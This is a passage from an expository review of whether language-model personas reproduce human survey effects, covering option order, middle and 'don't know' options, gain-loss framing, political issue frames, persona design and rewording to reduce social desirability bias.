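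A study that uses only one order can't detect these effects. Suchecki and Florès kept the order of answer options fixed for every persona, which they list as a limitation. The order of the questions can matter too, as *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) found when it shuffled a questionnaire.

Relabelling the options is an easy additional check. A person's choice between "more united" and "more divided" should hardly depend on whether the options are labelled A and B or R and S. If the simulated group's answers change substantially with the letters, at least part of its order effect is unrelated to how people read a list.

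### Middle options and "don't know"

People readily choose a middle option when a questionnaire offers one. In Pew's question about Trump and the Democratic leaders, 54% chose "both". When there is no middle option, people who would have chosen it tend to pick a neighbouring answer, such as "reduced somewhat", rather than an extreme one. When a question offers both a middle option and "don't know", people without a view split between them, so fewer people choose the middle option.

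Tjuatja and colleagues tested each change on 126 questions. In the middle-option test, the score is the increase in moderate answers when the middle option is removed. This reading of the score relies on the paper's statement that positive scores are human-like, because its printed example adds a middle option instead of removing one. Five of the six chat or instruction-tuned models, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, scored between 17 and 27 points, more than any base model. This is the opposite of the paper's general finding that further training makes models less sensitive to such changes.

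Removing the middle option can raise the share of moderate answers even if a model has no special tendency to choose them, because the answers that went to the middle are spread over the remaining options. Suppose a model chooses the middle option 40% of the time, the two moderate options 40% in total and the two extremes 20% in total. If the middle option is removed and the others keep their relative proportions, the moderate share rises from 40% to 67%. That 27-point increase is as large as any in the table. A high score may therefore mean only that a model often chose the middle option, and it doesn't show that these models are drawn to the centre as people are.

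A better measure would compare the moderate share after the change with the share that proportional redistribution predicts. If the actual share is higher, the displaced answers stayed near the centre. Tjuatja and colleagues' released data would be enough to calculate this for the models, but comparing them with people would also require human answers to both versions.

The two GPT-3.5 models' answers to the original questions were almost equally close to those of Pew's respondents, but removing the middle option shifted one model's answers by 25 points and the other's by 2. At least one model must therefore mispredict how people would respond to that change.

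The "don't know" scores have a similar problem. All three base models moved in the human direction, choosing the middle option 2 to 4 points less often when "don't know" was available. But adding a sixth option would also lower the rate at which a random respondent chooses the middle from 20% to 17%, a drop of 3.3 points. Since base models' answers to survey questions are close to random once the order is balanced, random choice may well explain their shift. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved in the opposite direction, choosing the middle option 12 points more often when "don't know" was available.

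Typing errors can't serve as a control for these two tests. The paper reports nearly the same typing-error figures for both, although one test scores the moderate options and the other scores the middle option, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

Rupprecht and colleagues found that adding a middle option to a four-point scale pulled the average answer towards the centre in all nine models. On other scales, only larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro moved consistently. With eleven options, every model except the smallest chose the middle one more often than any other. Rupprecht and colleagues compare this with an even spread of answers, but people's answers aren't evenly spread either, so it isn't clear whether the models overuse the midpoint.

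Removing "don't know" from the list barely changed the answers of Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-3.5, while those of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B moved slightly towards the centre, as the answers of people without a view would. This is probably because the first two models had fewer "don't know" answers to redistribute. They refused or failed to answer less than 10% of the time, while the other two often did so more than 30% of the time.

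A model can also avoid answering for reasons other than lacking an opinion. On questions about elections, Qwen 2.5 7B gave no usable answer 91% of the time, even with the original wording. Rupprecht and colleagues suspect restrictions on what the model may discuss. When they added the plea not to refuse, Qwen and Yi 1.5, another Chinese model, refused more often on most topics. In a simulated poll, the missing election answers would look like public uncertainty about elections, and a pollster who removed "don't know" to get firmer answers would be measuring how the model handles a restricted topic.

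## Gain and loss wording in risky choices

The most famous framing effect concerns a decision rather than an opinion. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme whose result was certain and one that was a gamble. Some read how many people each programme would save, and the others read how many would die.

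| Version | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will | 22% |

The outcomes are the same in both versions, because saving 200 of the 600 people means 400 die. Yet the sure programme was 50 percentage points less popular when the students read about deaths. With samples of that size, the 95% range for the gap is about 40 to 60 points. A 50-point gap means at least half of such a group would choose the sure programme under one description and the gamble under the other.

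On average, the gamble saves 200 of the 600 people, the same number as the sure programme. Someone who cares only about the average number of survivors has no reason to prefer either, but a cautious person can sensibly prefer the sure one. Description invariance only rules out preferring one programme in the first version and the other in the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording can move that point. If the options mention lives saved, the reference point is all 600 people dying, so every survivor is a gain. If the options mention deaths, the reference point is everyone living, so every death is a loss. In both cases, each additional life affects the judgment less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than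 three times as good as saving 200, and losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400.

Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, gives the value function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992:

$$v(x) = x^{0.88} \ \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(x) = -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} \ \text{ for losses}.$$

In the first version, the sure programme is worth $v(200) = 106$ and the gamble is worth $\tfrac{1}{3}v(600) = 93$, so the sure programme has the higher value. In the second version, the sure programme is worth $v(-400) = -439$ and the gamble is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}v(-600) = -418$, so the gamble has the higher value. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. It multiplies both options in the second version, so it can't change which has the higher value, and the reversal comes from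 the curvature set by the exponent of 0.88.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are lower than the probabilities themselves when those are moderate or high. This shifts choices in the same direction, because the gamble looks less promising when the options describe lives saved and less threatening when they describe deaths.

### How large the effect is in people

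Later research found an effect about half as large as in 1981. Kühberger and two co-authors (1999) pooled more than 40 studies of problems like the outbreak one, and found that 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% chose the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. DeKay and co-authors (2022) varied the topic (human lives, money, animals or crops), the size of the stakes, the probabilities, the order of the options and the layout. The effect persisted under almost all of these changes and averaged about 26 points.

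Other analyses report Cohen's $d$. Kühberger's review lists a value of 0.31 from a 1998 analysis of about 30,000 participants, 0.52 from a 2018 update that corrected for publication bias, and 0.60 from the Many Labs project. An effect of 0.60 is roughly equivalent to a rise from 36% to 64%. In the 2018 update, the effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on how researchers set up the task. McDonald et al. (2021) analyzed positive and negative wording in moral judgments and found a similar average of 0.50 in experiments where different people read the two versions. Their analysis covered 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found some evidence of publication bias.

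An accurate simulation of the general public should therefore show a gap of roughly 20 to 30 points on a typical problem of this kind. A simulated group with a 50-point gap would match the textbook result but exaggerate the effect found in most other samples.

People's answers also depart from prospect theory in ways that a simulation would need to reproduce. Taken literally, the theory predicts that everyone takes the sure gain and everyone gambles to avoid the sure loss, which would be a 100-point effect. Kühberger points out that the theory does not predict how much people's choices will vary. The 1992 version also predicts that the pattern reverses when probabilities are low, with people gambling on gains and accepting sure losses, but the 1999 analysis found no such reversal.

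The effect can disappear when the sure option is described completely, as it did in an experiment by James Druckman that Kühberger reports. The option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". This wording includes both the positive and the negative word and also both numbers, so it's unclear which removed the effect. The usual version leaves readers to work out what happens to the other 400. If some readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the gain and loss versions aren't equivalent for them.

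### Gambles with the sign reversed

Researchers have given language models problems like this since GPT-3. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, mention that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023) found a framing effect in GPT-3 with classic vignettes. The result is now mostly of historical interest, and GPT-3 may well have seen the vignettes in training.

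Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 recent models with 360 American adults on three pairs of gambles. One pair offered a choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. Each pair had a gain version and a loss version. Some questions stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from which to infer them. The researchers also varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice, which made 324 questions per model. They collected ten answers to each.

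Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, and the change between gains and losses had almost no effect on them. It strongly affected chat models such as GPT-4.1. On the paper's measure of sensitivity to framing, people were much closer to the reasoning models than to the chat models.

Across all the questions, though, chat models' choices resembled people's slightly more than reasoning models' did. The resemblance was weak in both groups. Among the seven leading commercial and open models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people's choices, at 0.42. Of the 54 basic questions, 48 showed past payoffs instead of stated odds, so this figure is fairly weak evidence about choices described in words.

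The finding about frames is harder to interpret, because "loss" has an unusual meaning in this experiment. The appendix lists each gamble once, with "Lose" in brackets for the loss version. So the loss version of the example offers a choice between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. One version makes the person richer and the other makes them poorer, whereas both versions of the outbreak problem describe the same deaths and survivors.

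In a separate problem, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students one choice between gains and one between losses. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. This shows that people treat risk differently for gains and losses. This difference isn't a framing effect in the sense used here, because winning and losing money are different outcomes.

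Ge and colleagues' formula for consistency fits the reversed payoffs. If $p_{\text{gain}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ are the shares choosing the same option in the two versions, the score for one question is

$$1 - \left| p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}}) \right|.$$

A choice counts as consistent if it switches between the gamble and the certain option when gains become losses. This is correct for someone who wants the highest average payoff. The 80% chance of 5,000 is worth 4,000 on average, so it is better than a certain 3,500 as a gain and worse as a loss. But the formula gives strange results for other behaviour, as the table shows. The first three rows use this gamble, and the last two use the outbreak problem.

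| Behaviour | Share choosing the option in the gain version | Share choosing it in the loss version | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher average payoff (option: the gamble) | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount (option: the gamble) | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| The students of 1981 (option: the sure programme) | 72% | 22% | 0.94 |
| A group that ignores the wording (option: the sure programme) | 72% | 72% | 0.56 |

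A group showing the classic framing effect would score 0.94, and a group with no framing effect would score 0.56. A high score in this experiment is therefore not evidence that a person or a model would ignore a change from "saved" to "die".

The formula also helps explain why people could score like reasoning models without behaving like them. A reasoning model scores well by reliably picking the better payoff. People were much more divided than the models, and a group that splits nearly evenly on both versions automatically scores well. People's choices were almost uncorrelated with those of an ideal payoff maximiser (0.14), while the correlations for the leading reasoning models ranged from 0.86 to 1.

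The chat models' low scores may partly reflect how heavily their choices depended on which option came first. A model that always picks the first option chooses the same gamble in both versions. If the researchers calculated the score separately for each order, as the formula suggests, that model would score 0 and look extremely sensitive to framing, even though it ignores the content of the question.

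A reasoning model's preference for the higher average payoff also does not predict its answer to the outbreak problem, because both programmes save 200 people on average. The model has to choose on some other basis, which could be the wording.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on medical, financial, career and legal decisions, describing the same outcomes in two ways. Replacing a chance of success with the matching chance of failure changed the recommendation in 32.4% of matched sets, nearly always to or from "uncertain". The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so reasoning models may be more sensitive to equivalent descriptions than Ge and colleagues' experiment suggests.

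### The same outcomes described twice

Chandramouli and Gernand's November 2026 experiment is closer to the original problem. They used four scenarios: a disease outbreak, a reserve fund at risk, a storm that threatens municipal equipment, and a wildfire. In each, the sure option keeps 200 of 600 units ($200,000 of $600,000 for the fund), and the gamble keeps either everything or nothing. The researchers wrote a gain version and a loss version of every scenario, so each topic appeared equally often in both frames in the main comparison.

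They ran six models with no separate reasoning step and collected 11,519 choices. In some runs the model saw only the scenario. In others it could first open two, three or four of seven information cards, which covered topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table gives the main results, with gaps calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Sure option, gain wording, no cards | Sure option, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to four cards |
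|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 points | 7 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 points | 6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 66 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 points | 4 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 points | 10 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 points | 32 points |

With no cards, every model shifted in the human direction, and most shifted too far. If the human effect in these scenarios is about 26 points, the effect ratio ranges from about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3 for Llama 4 Maverick. This comparison is rough because nobody has given people both versions of these four scenarios. But DeKay and co-authors found that the human effect changes little between topics, so a true human effect of 60 or 70 points here would be surprising.

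Gemini also matches people less closely than its ratio suggests. It chose the sure option 97% and 70% of the time, while the human figures in the 1999 analysis were 63% and 41%. The gap between the two wordings is close to the human gap, but both of Gemini's percentages are about 30 points too high.

The gaps may be oversized partly because each model's answers vary so little. Three of the six models chose the sure option in at least 98% of the gain runs. Over a third of people, by contrast, gamble even under the gain wording, and many of them would presumably gamble under either wording.

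### How much depends on the exact sentences

Each original scenario also had two paraphrases with the same numbers, options and frame. With no cards, the gap between gain and loss wording varied across the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Each version had 60 runs per frame, so chance could easily produce a spread of 7 points but not one of 50. For at least one model, paraphrasing alone changed the framing effect by as much as the whole effect in the 1981 experiment.

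The paraphrases aren't perfect controls. In one version of the outbreak problem, "exactly 200 people" will be saved, which rules out the reading that at least 200 will be. People might react to "exactly" too, but there are no human answers to the paraphrases to check this against.

The information cards reduced the gap in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit; the exception was GPT-4o-mini with four cards. The researchers could establish that the gap was under 10 points in only two combinations. For both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, the gap grew as the limit rose from two cards to four.

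The cards could have narrowed the gap between gain and loss wording without making the models less sensitive to framing. Most of the details on the cards count against the gamble. In the outbreak scenario, for example, its effect is delayed by two weeks and its side effects are unknown. The models already chose the sure option nearly every time under gain wording, so a push towards it would mainly raise the figure under loss wording and shrink the gap. The cards also mix the two frames, because one describes what each option saves and another describes what it loses. Druckman's complete description did something similar, and it removed the framing effect in people. Models with cards also answered in two steps instead of one.

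For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from one scenario, the outbreak worded as deaths. GPT-4.1 chose the sure option, "400 people will die for certain", in 73% of runs, and GPT-4o chose it in 66%. Both chose the sure option at least 96% of the time in every other scenario. Excluding the outbreak, their gaps with cards were between 0 and 3 points.

This scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's problem, so the models may have been repeating a pattern from their training text. They may also have been reacting to the mention of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test either explanation, and they note that the two versions may not be exact complements. The scenario's introduction makes this more likely, because it describes an outbreak "expected to affect 600 people", whereas the 1981 disease was expected to kill them. A reader of the gain version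 can suppose that some of the 400 people who aren't saved will fall ill and recover, but the loss version states that they die. Preferring the gamble in the loss version could then be a reasonable response to a worse sure option.

A version of the problem about an outbreak among farm animals would help to separate these explanations, because it still involves deaths but looks less like the textbook problem. If the gap persisted, memory of the human version would be a less likely cause.

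The famous outbreak problem doesn't explain the framing effect found without cards. Chandramouli and Gernand compared the gain and loss frames separately in the original scenarios, where the outbreak appears only as a gain, and in the rewritten ones, where it appears only as a loss. All six models had a gap of at least 23 points between frames in both comparisons.

### The student comparison

Chandramouli and Gernand also surveyed 198 students at Penn State, who made 792 decisions. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the sure option in 69% of decisions under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. The difference, calculated before rounding those percentages, is about 19 points, with a 95% range of 8 to 30. It resembles the human effect in the meta-analyses, but the survey can't separate wording from several other possible causes.

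Each topic appeared in only one frame, with the outbreak and the reserve fund as gains and the storm and the wildfire as losses. People may be more willing to gamble with equipment and forest than with lives and savings, regardless of the wording. The two gain scenarios also always came first, so students may have been more tired or less careful by the time they reached the losses.

The students also chose how many cards to open. They opened at most one in 28% of the gain decisions but in 54% of the loss decisions, so the comparison probably involves different kinds of students with different levels of attention. Counting every decision removes this problem. Students then chose the sure option in 67% of decisions under gain wording and 56% under loss wording, a difference of 11 points. That difference still mixes the effect of wording with those of topic and order, so neither it nor the earlier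 figure can serve as the human effect in an effect ratio.

The survey is more useful for comparing how often students and GPT-4.1 chose the sure option. When students had opened two or more cards, they chose it in 67% of the gain decisions and 63% of the loss decisions. With two to four cards on the same four scenarios, GPT-4.1 chose it in all 180 gain runs and 179 of 180 loss runs. The difference between gain and loss wording is small for both, but students chose the gamble in about a third of their decisions, while GPT-4.1 almost never did.

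### What personas would need to add

None of these three 2026 studies used personas. Ge and colleagues introduced the options and asked for a choice. Zhang and colleagues asked for advice. Chandramouli and Gernand told each model it was participating in a decision-making study, but gave it no age, occupation or other traits. A figure such as GPT-4o's 59% therefore doesn't represent a split in opinion among people.

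If 63% of human respondents choose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, and nobody shifts in the opposite direction, then 41% take the sure option under both wordings, 37% gamble under both, and 22% switch. To simulate this group faithfully, personas would have to produce all three kinds of respondent in about those proportions. If the personas only made every simulated person slightly more cautious, almost the whole group could still switch.

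Druckman's complete description would make a good second test. A simulated group should show a gap of 20 to 30 points between a sure option that mentions only the people saved and one that mentions only the people who die, and little or no gap when the option mentions both. A model that had learned to choose the gamble whenever the word "die" appears would probably fail, because the complete description also contains that word. Low-probability gambles would test whether a model is applying the 1992 version of prospect theory, because the theory predicts a reversal there and people don't show one.

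A persona's traits shouldn't change the size of the effect much. Kühberger found that susceptibility to framing had no consistent link to thinking style and varied little with age or skill with numbers. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in university faculty and physicians as in students. A model might give professors and doctors consistent answers and make everyone else switch, because that fits a common idea of who is susceptible to framing. The model's average effect could still match the human average, so a researcher would need to compare types of persona to detect the problem.

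## Political issue frames and changed labels

Simulations of political opinion usually use personas, unlike the experiments on risky choices, so they come closest to showing how a simulated group reacts when the frame changes.

### Two large effects in people

In 1997 Thomas Nelson and two co-authors studied how news coverage affects tolerance of a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) describes the two articles used in the study. One emphasised the Klan's right to speak and the public's right to hear it, and the other emphasised possible violence. People who read the free-speech article were more willing to allow the rally.

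Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) tested the same contrast in a single survey question about whether to allow a hate group's rally. When the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, 85% would allow the rally, compared with 45% when it began by mentioning the risk of violence. People who heard both considerations tended to answer according to their own values, so a faithful simulation's answers should shift strongly in response to either one alone and much less in response to both together.

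Changing a label can have a large effect on survey answers. The General Social Survey asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various problems, and since 1984 it has asked some randomly chosen respondents about "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". Kenneth Rasinski reported in 1989 that about 20% of those asked about welfare thought the country spent too little on it, compared with about 65% of those asked about assistance to the poor.

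The labels differ in meaning. Tom Smith, who directed the survey, argued that "welfare" also makes people think of waste and bureaucracy. Someone could consistently want more help for poor people and less of it as welfare payments. A model might therefore reproduce part of the gap just by having learned what each label usually refers to.

I know of no published simulation of either experiment. Both would be easy to run with personas, but a match would be weak evidence because many textbooks describe the results. Effects of 40 or 45 points are also a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary news frame.

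### Simulated voters and four news frames

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) simulated an experiment that Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Mummolo published in 2017. Four groups each saw a news-style passage about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. They and a control group then rated federal spending in those four areas and on help for the poor. The human data came from a later replication in an American probability panel and on MTurk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

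Four frames and five spending areas give 20 effects to compare. Each effect is the average answer in a framed group minus the average in the control group, divided by the standard deviation of the human control group's answers. Among people, a frame moved answers about its own topic by 0.10 standard deviations on average, which would be about 5 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

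Bang and colleagues simulated 400 respondents per frame. The simplest personas gave only age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Two chat models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-26B, answered as these respondents, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer option. The table also includes results for richer personas.

| Model and personas | Average effect on the frame's own topic | Effect ratio | Correlation with the 20 human effects | Root-mean-square error |
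|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, demographic | 0.64 | 6.3 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Qwen, richer | 0.39 | 3.8 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, demographic | 0.45 | 4.4 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Gemma, richer | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Qwen's demographic personas reacted more than six times as strongly as people did. On the evenly split question, their shift would be about 32 points instead of 5. Yet Qwen reproduced the human pattern well, because the frames and spending areas with larger effects on people also tended to have larger effects on its personas. Gemma exaggerated the effects less but matched the pattern less closely.

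The correlation of 0.85 may be less impressive than it sounds. Hopkins and Mummolo found that frames mostly affected opinion on their own issue, with little spillover to others. A model could match much of that pattern by linking an article about crime more closely to crime spending than to health spending.

Qwen's errors also seem to go beyond its average overreaction. If it had exceeded the human effect by 0.54 in each of the four cases where frame and topic match, and made no other errors, its root-mean-square error over the 20 effects would have been 0.24. It was actually 0.44, so either Qwen's reactions to the four frames were very uneven, or the frames also changed its answers about unrelated spending.

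Inattentive human respondents could explain a little of the excess. Adam Berinsky and co-authors repeated the Klan experiment in 2014 with four checks on whether people were reading the instructions, and between 69% and 81% passed each one. The framing effect was weaker among people who passed at most one check than among those who passed all four. Allowing for errors in the checks, Nakamura and Imai estimate a larger effect among attentive people than in the full sample. No one in a simulated group skips the article, because its full text is in the model's prompt.

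But if a quarter of Hopkins and Mummolo's respondents had ignored the frame, the effect among the rest would have been only 0.13. Inattention could explain the gap between the human effect and Qwen's 0.64 only if about 84% of respondents had ignored the frame.

Bang and colleagues also tried calibration, which adjusts simulated answers to match the human totals. They fitted the adjustment on the simulated control group and applied it unchanged to the four framed groups. Fitting each framed group to its own human result would have built the correct effect into the simulation. Calibration made the overreaction slightly worse, raising the effects for demographic personas from 0.64 to 0.69 in Qwen and from 0.45 to 0.48 in Gemma. A simulated group can therefore match the human answers under neutral conditions and still react far too strongly to a frame.

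### What the richer personas add

Answers simulated with demographic personas track party too closely. In Bang and colleagues' comparisons with three American surveys, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in simulated answers as in people's answers. The same ratio between two random samples of real people was at most 1.2. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated with each other as real opinions were.

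The highest figures came from GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model that answered all of a persona's questions in one call. That set-up may have encouraged consistent answers, so it isn't clear how much of the excess comes from the model itself. The researchers didn't run the framing test on this model.

One remedy is to make the answers more random, for instance by raising the temperature. This weakens the correlations, but it also makes each simulated person unreliable. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8% of cases. With the usual remedies, Qwen's personas did so in 15% to 18% of cases.

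Bang and colleagues instead add stable differences between people of the same party. Each richer persona gets three extra pieces of description, drawn at random and not taken from any real respondent's answers:

- a level of political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, middling for 35% and low for 40%
- the importance the person gives to six values, such as tradition, security and personal success
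- a statement for each issue of how the person's views compare with those of people who share their general politics.

Less engaged personas depart from their party more often. Highly engaged personas have no stated departures, while those with low engagement are described as "about the same" as their political allies on only 19% of issues. One persona in the paper is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is somewhat more conservative than most such people on climate change but noticeably more liberal on regulating banks.

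With these additions, the average on-topic effect fell from 0.64 to 0.39 in Qwen and from 0.45 to 0.31 in Gemma. This removed a little under half of Qwen's excess over the human effect and two-fifths of Gemma's. A model whose answers did not change with the frames at all would have missed the average human effect by only 0.10, less than any of the four simulations did, but it would not have reproduced the pattern that makes the simulations interesting.

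I doubt that following the party line alone caused the overreaction. On this survey, party explained 3.7 times the human share of variance in Gemma's answers and 2.7 times in Qwen's, yet Gemma reacted less to the frames than Qwen did. Two models are too few to settle the matter.

The richer personas might also react less because they already state views on crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus, the subjects of the four frames in the framing test. For example, describing a persona as noticeably more conservative than its allies on health care could lead the model to give less weight to an article on that subject. The longer description might also dilute the article. Bang and colleagues found that descriptions of hobbies and routines didn't fix the correlations between opinions, but they report no such control for framing.

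Their personas also represent disengaged people differently than Zaller and Feldman do. A disengaged persona has unusual but stable opinions, much as Christopher Achen argued real people do. It doesn't have conflicting considerations that a new frame could bring to mind. If ambivalence causes much of the human framing effect, these personas might come closer to the right average even though the wrong personas change their answers. Measuring framing effects separately for personas with high, middling and low engagement would be informative, especially alongside the same breakdown for people.

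Bang and colleagues make each persona answer more consistently by raising its probabilities to a power and rescaling them, but this sharpening can also exaggerate the persona's reaction to a frame. At the setting they chose, the power is about 6.7. If a persona's probability of saying yes rose from 45% before the frame to 55% after it, the sharpened probability would rise from 21% to 79%, turning a 10-point reaction into a 58-point one. Few personas can have been this close to 50%, because sharpening raised Qwen's calibrated effect only from 0.69 to 0.73 with demographic personas. But its root-mean-square error with those personas rose from 0.48 to 0.70. With richer personas, the error barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.28.

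### Predicting the results of survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested many more treatments in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had preregistered all the experiments, which limits the chance that they reported only the successful results.

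GPT-4 received the experimental text, the question, its answer scale and the profile of an invented participant. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, the profiles covered age, education, ethnicity, gender, party identification and ideology. The researchers then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as they would have compared people's answers.

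The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as the pooled forecasts of human judges did. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 for an earlier version of the study with 476 effects. Once their scale is corrected, predictions with that correlation account for about 72% of the variation in the real effects.

The simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones, so their scale needs correcting. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to taz. GPT-4 could rank messages well and still badly misjudge how many people a message would sway.

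GPT-4's success doesn't seem to come from memorizing the results, because the correlation remained high for the many studies that had not been published or posted when its training data ended. The model may still know about similar treatments tested earlier, though.

The correlation was lower across 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once, but it was comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. He also notes some differences in accuracy between groups, with more accurate predictions for white and Republican samples.

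The 70 experiments cover a broad range of treatments rather than matched wordings. The study is therefore good evidence that simulated groups can be used to rank the effects of persuasive texts, but only indirect evidence about the effects of small changes in question wording.

A researcher can correct exaggerated simulated effects with a fixed adjustment, such as halving them, only if the exaggeration is stable. In Bang and colleagues' framing test, the simulated effect was between 3.1 and 7.2 times as large as the human effect, depending on the model, the personas and how the answers were processed. A correction learned from one set of experiments may not work for another, and the researcher needs human results to check it.

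Training models on experiments might reduce the problem at its source. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. The strongest model's predictions aligned 36% better with the distributions of people's answers in studies left out of its training. This does not necessarily mean that it predicted the experiments' effects better.

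### Forecasting an effect and producing one

A researcher can also ask a model to predict the size of an effect directly, without simulating people. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for the forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5.

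When a model forecasts the welfare effect, its prompt can include both labels, and it can use the facts that "welfare" is unpopular and that most experimental effects are small. In a simulation, each persona gets only one label and gives one person's answer, so no single answer contains an estimate of the effect.

This may help explain why simulated effects are too large. Nothing in a persona's prompt indicates that people who read a news article about crime usually give nearly the same answers as people who didn't. The article is one of the few things in the prompt, so the model may give it more weight than a distracted reader would. I don't think this can be the whole explanation, because human forecasters also exaggerate effects, even though they can consider both conditions at once.

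A forecast also gives less information than a simulation. It might correctly put the welfare gap at 45 points without showing who changes their answer or how much support each label would get. A simulation provides all of that, but the wording can change the kind of person the model simulates, a problem that a direct forecast avoids.

The two methods overlap in practice. Ashokkumar and colleagues inferred effects from separate simulated answers, so by this definition their simulated people produced the effects. But a prompt can ask the model either to speak as a person or to estimate how that person would respond, and an estimate is closer to a forecast. Gui and Toubia's improved pricing prompt also moved the model's role closer to forecasting.

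Running both methods on one model would show whether its personas reflect what it knows about the group. Suppose a model correctly forecasts a 45-point gap between the two labels, but its personas differ by only 10 points. A better description of the respondents might then help more than a more knowledgeable model, since the information is already in the model but doesn't show up in the personas' answers. Accurate personas with a poor forecast would be better evidence that the simulation captures how people react to the words, since the model couldn't be copying an effect it can't forecast.

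### Rewording questions to correct the answers

The studies above keep the question fixed and try to improve the simulated people. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) instead changed the question to try to reduce social desirability bias in simulated groups. This bias is the tendency to give answers that others would approve of.

They used ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies and 5,441 simulated respondents, each described by eight attributes, including party and ideology. They then measured how far the simulated answers leaned towards the socially approved option compared with the human answers. On a scale where 0 is a match and 1 the largest possible lean, the average over nine questions was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B. (One question about the economy had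 no approved answer.)

The most successful change was to ask about the persona in the third person, as in "How would this respondent assess…". On its own, this reduced the average distance from the human lean by 0.064 for the smaller Llama and by 0.043 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both reductions were statistically significant across the nine questions. For the larger Llama, the distance grew slightly, but the uncertainty interval included zero.

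For four questions, the researchers went further and replaced evaluative words, relabelled answers or, in one case, asked about a refugee policy instead of refugees as a group. These edits improved results for some combinations of model and question and worsened them for others.

On every question with an approved answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so a change that reduces the lean may be correcting a political bias as much as a bias towards approved answers. Chapala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two. They suggest that using the third person may make the model behave less as if it is being evaluated, make it less likely to agree with the user, or switch it from playing a person to predicting what people say. In the last case, the improvement would come from forecasting.

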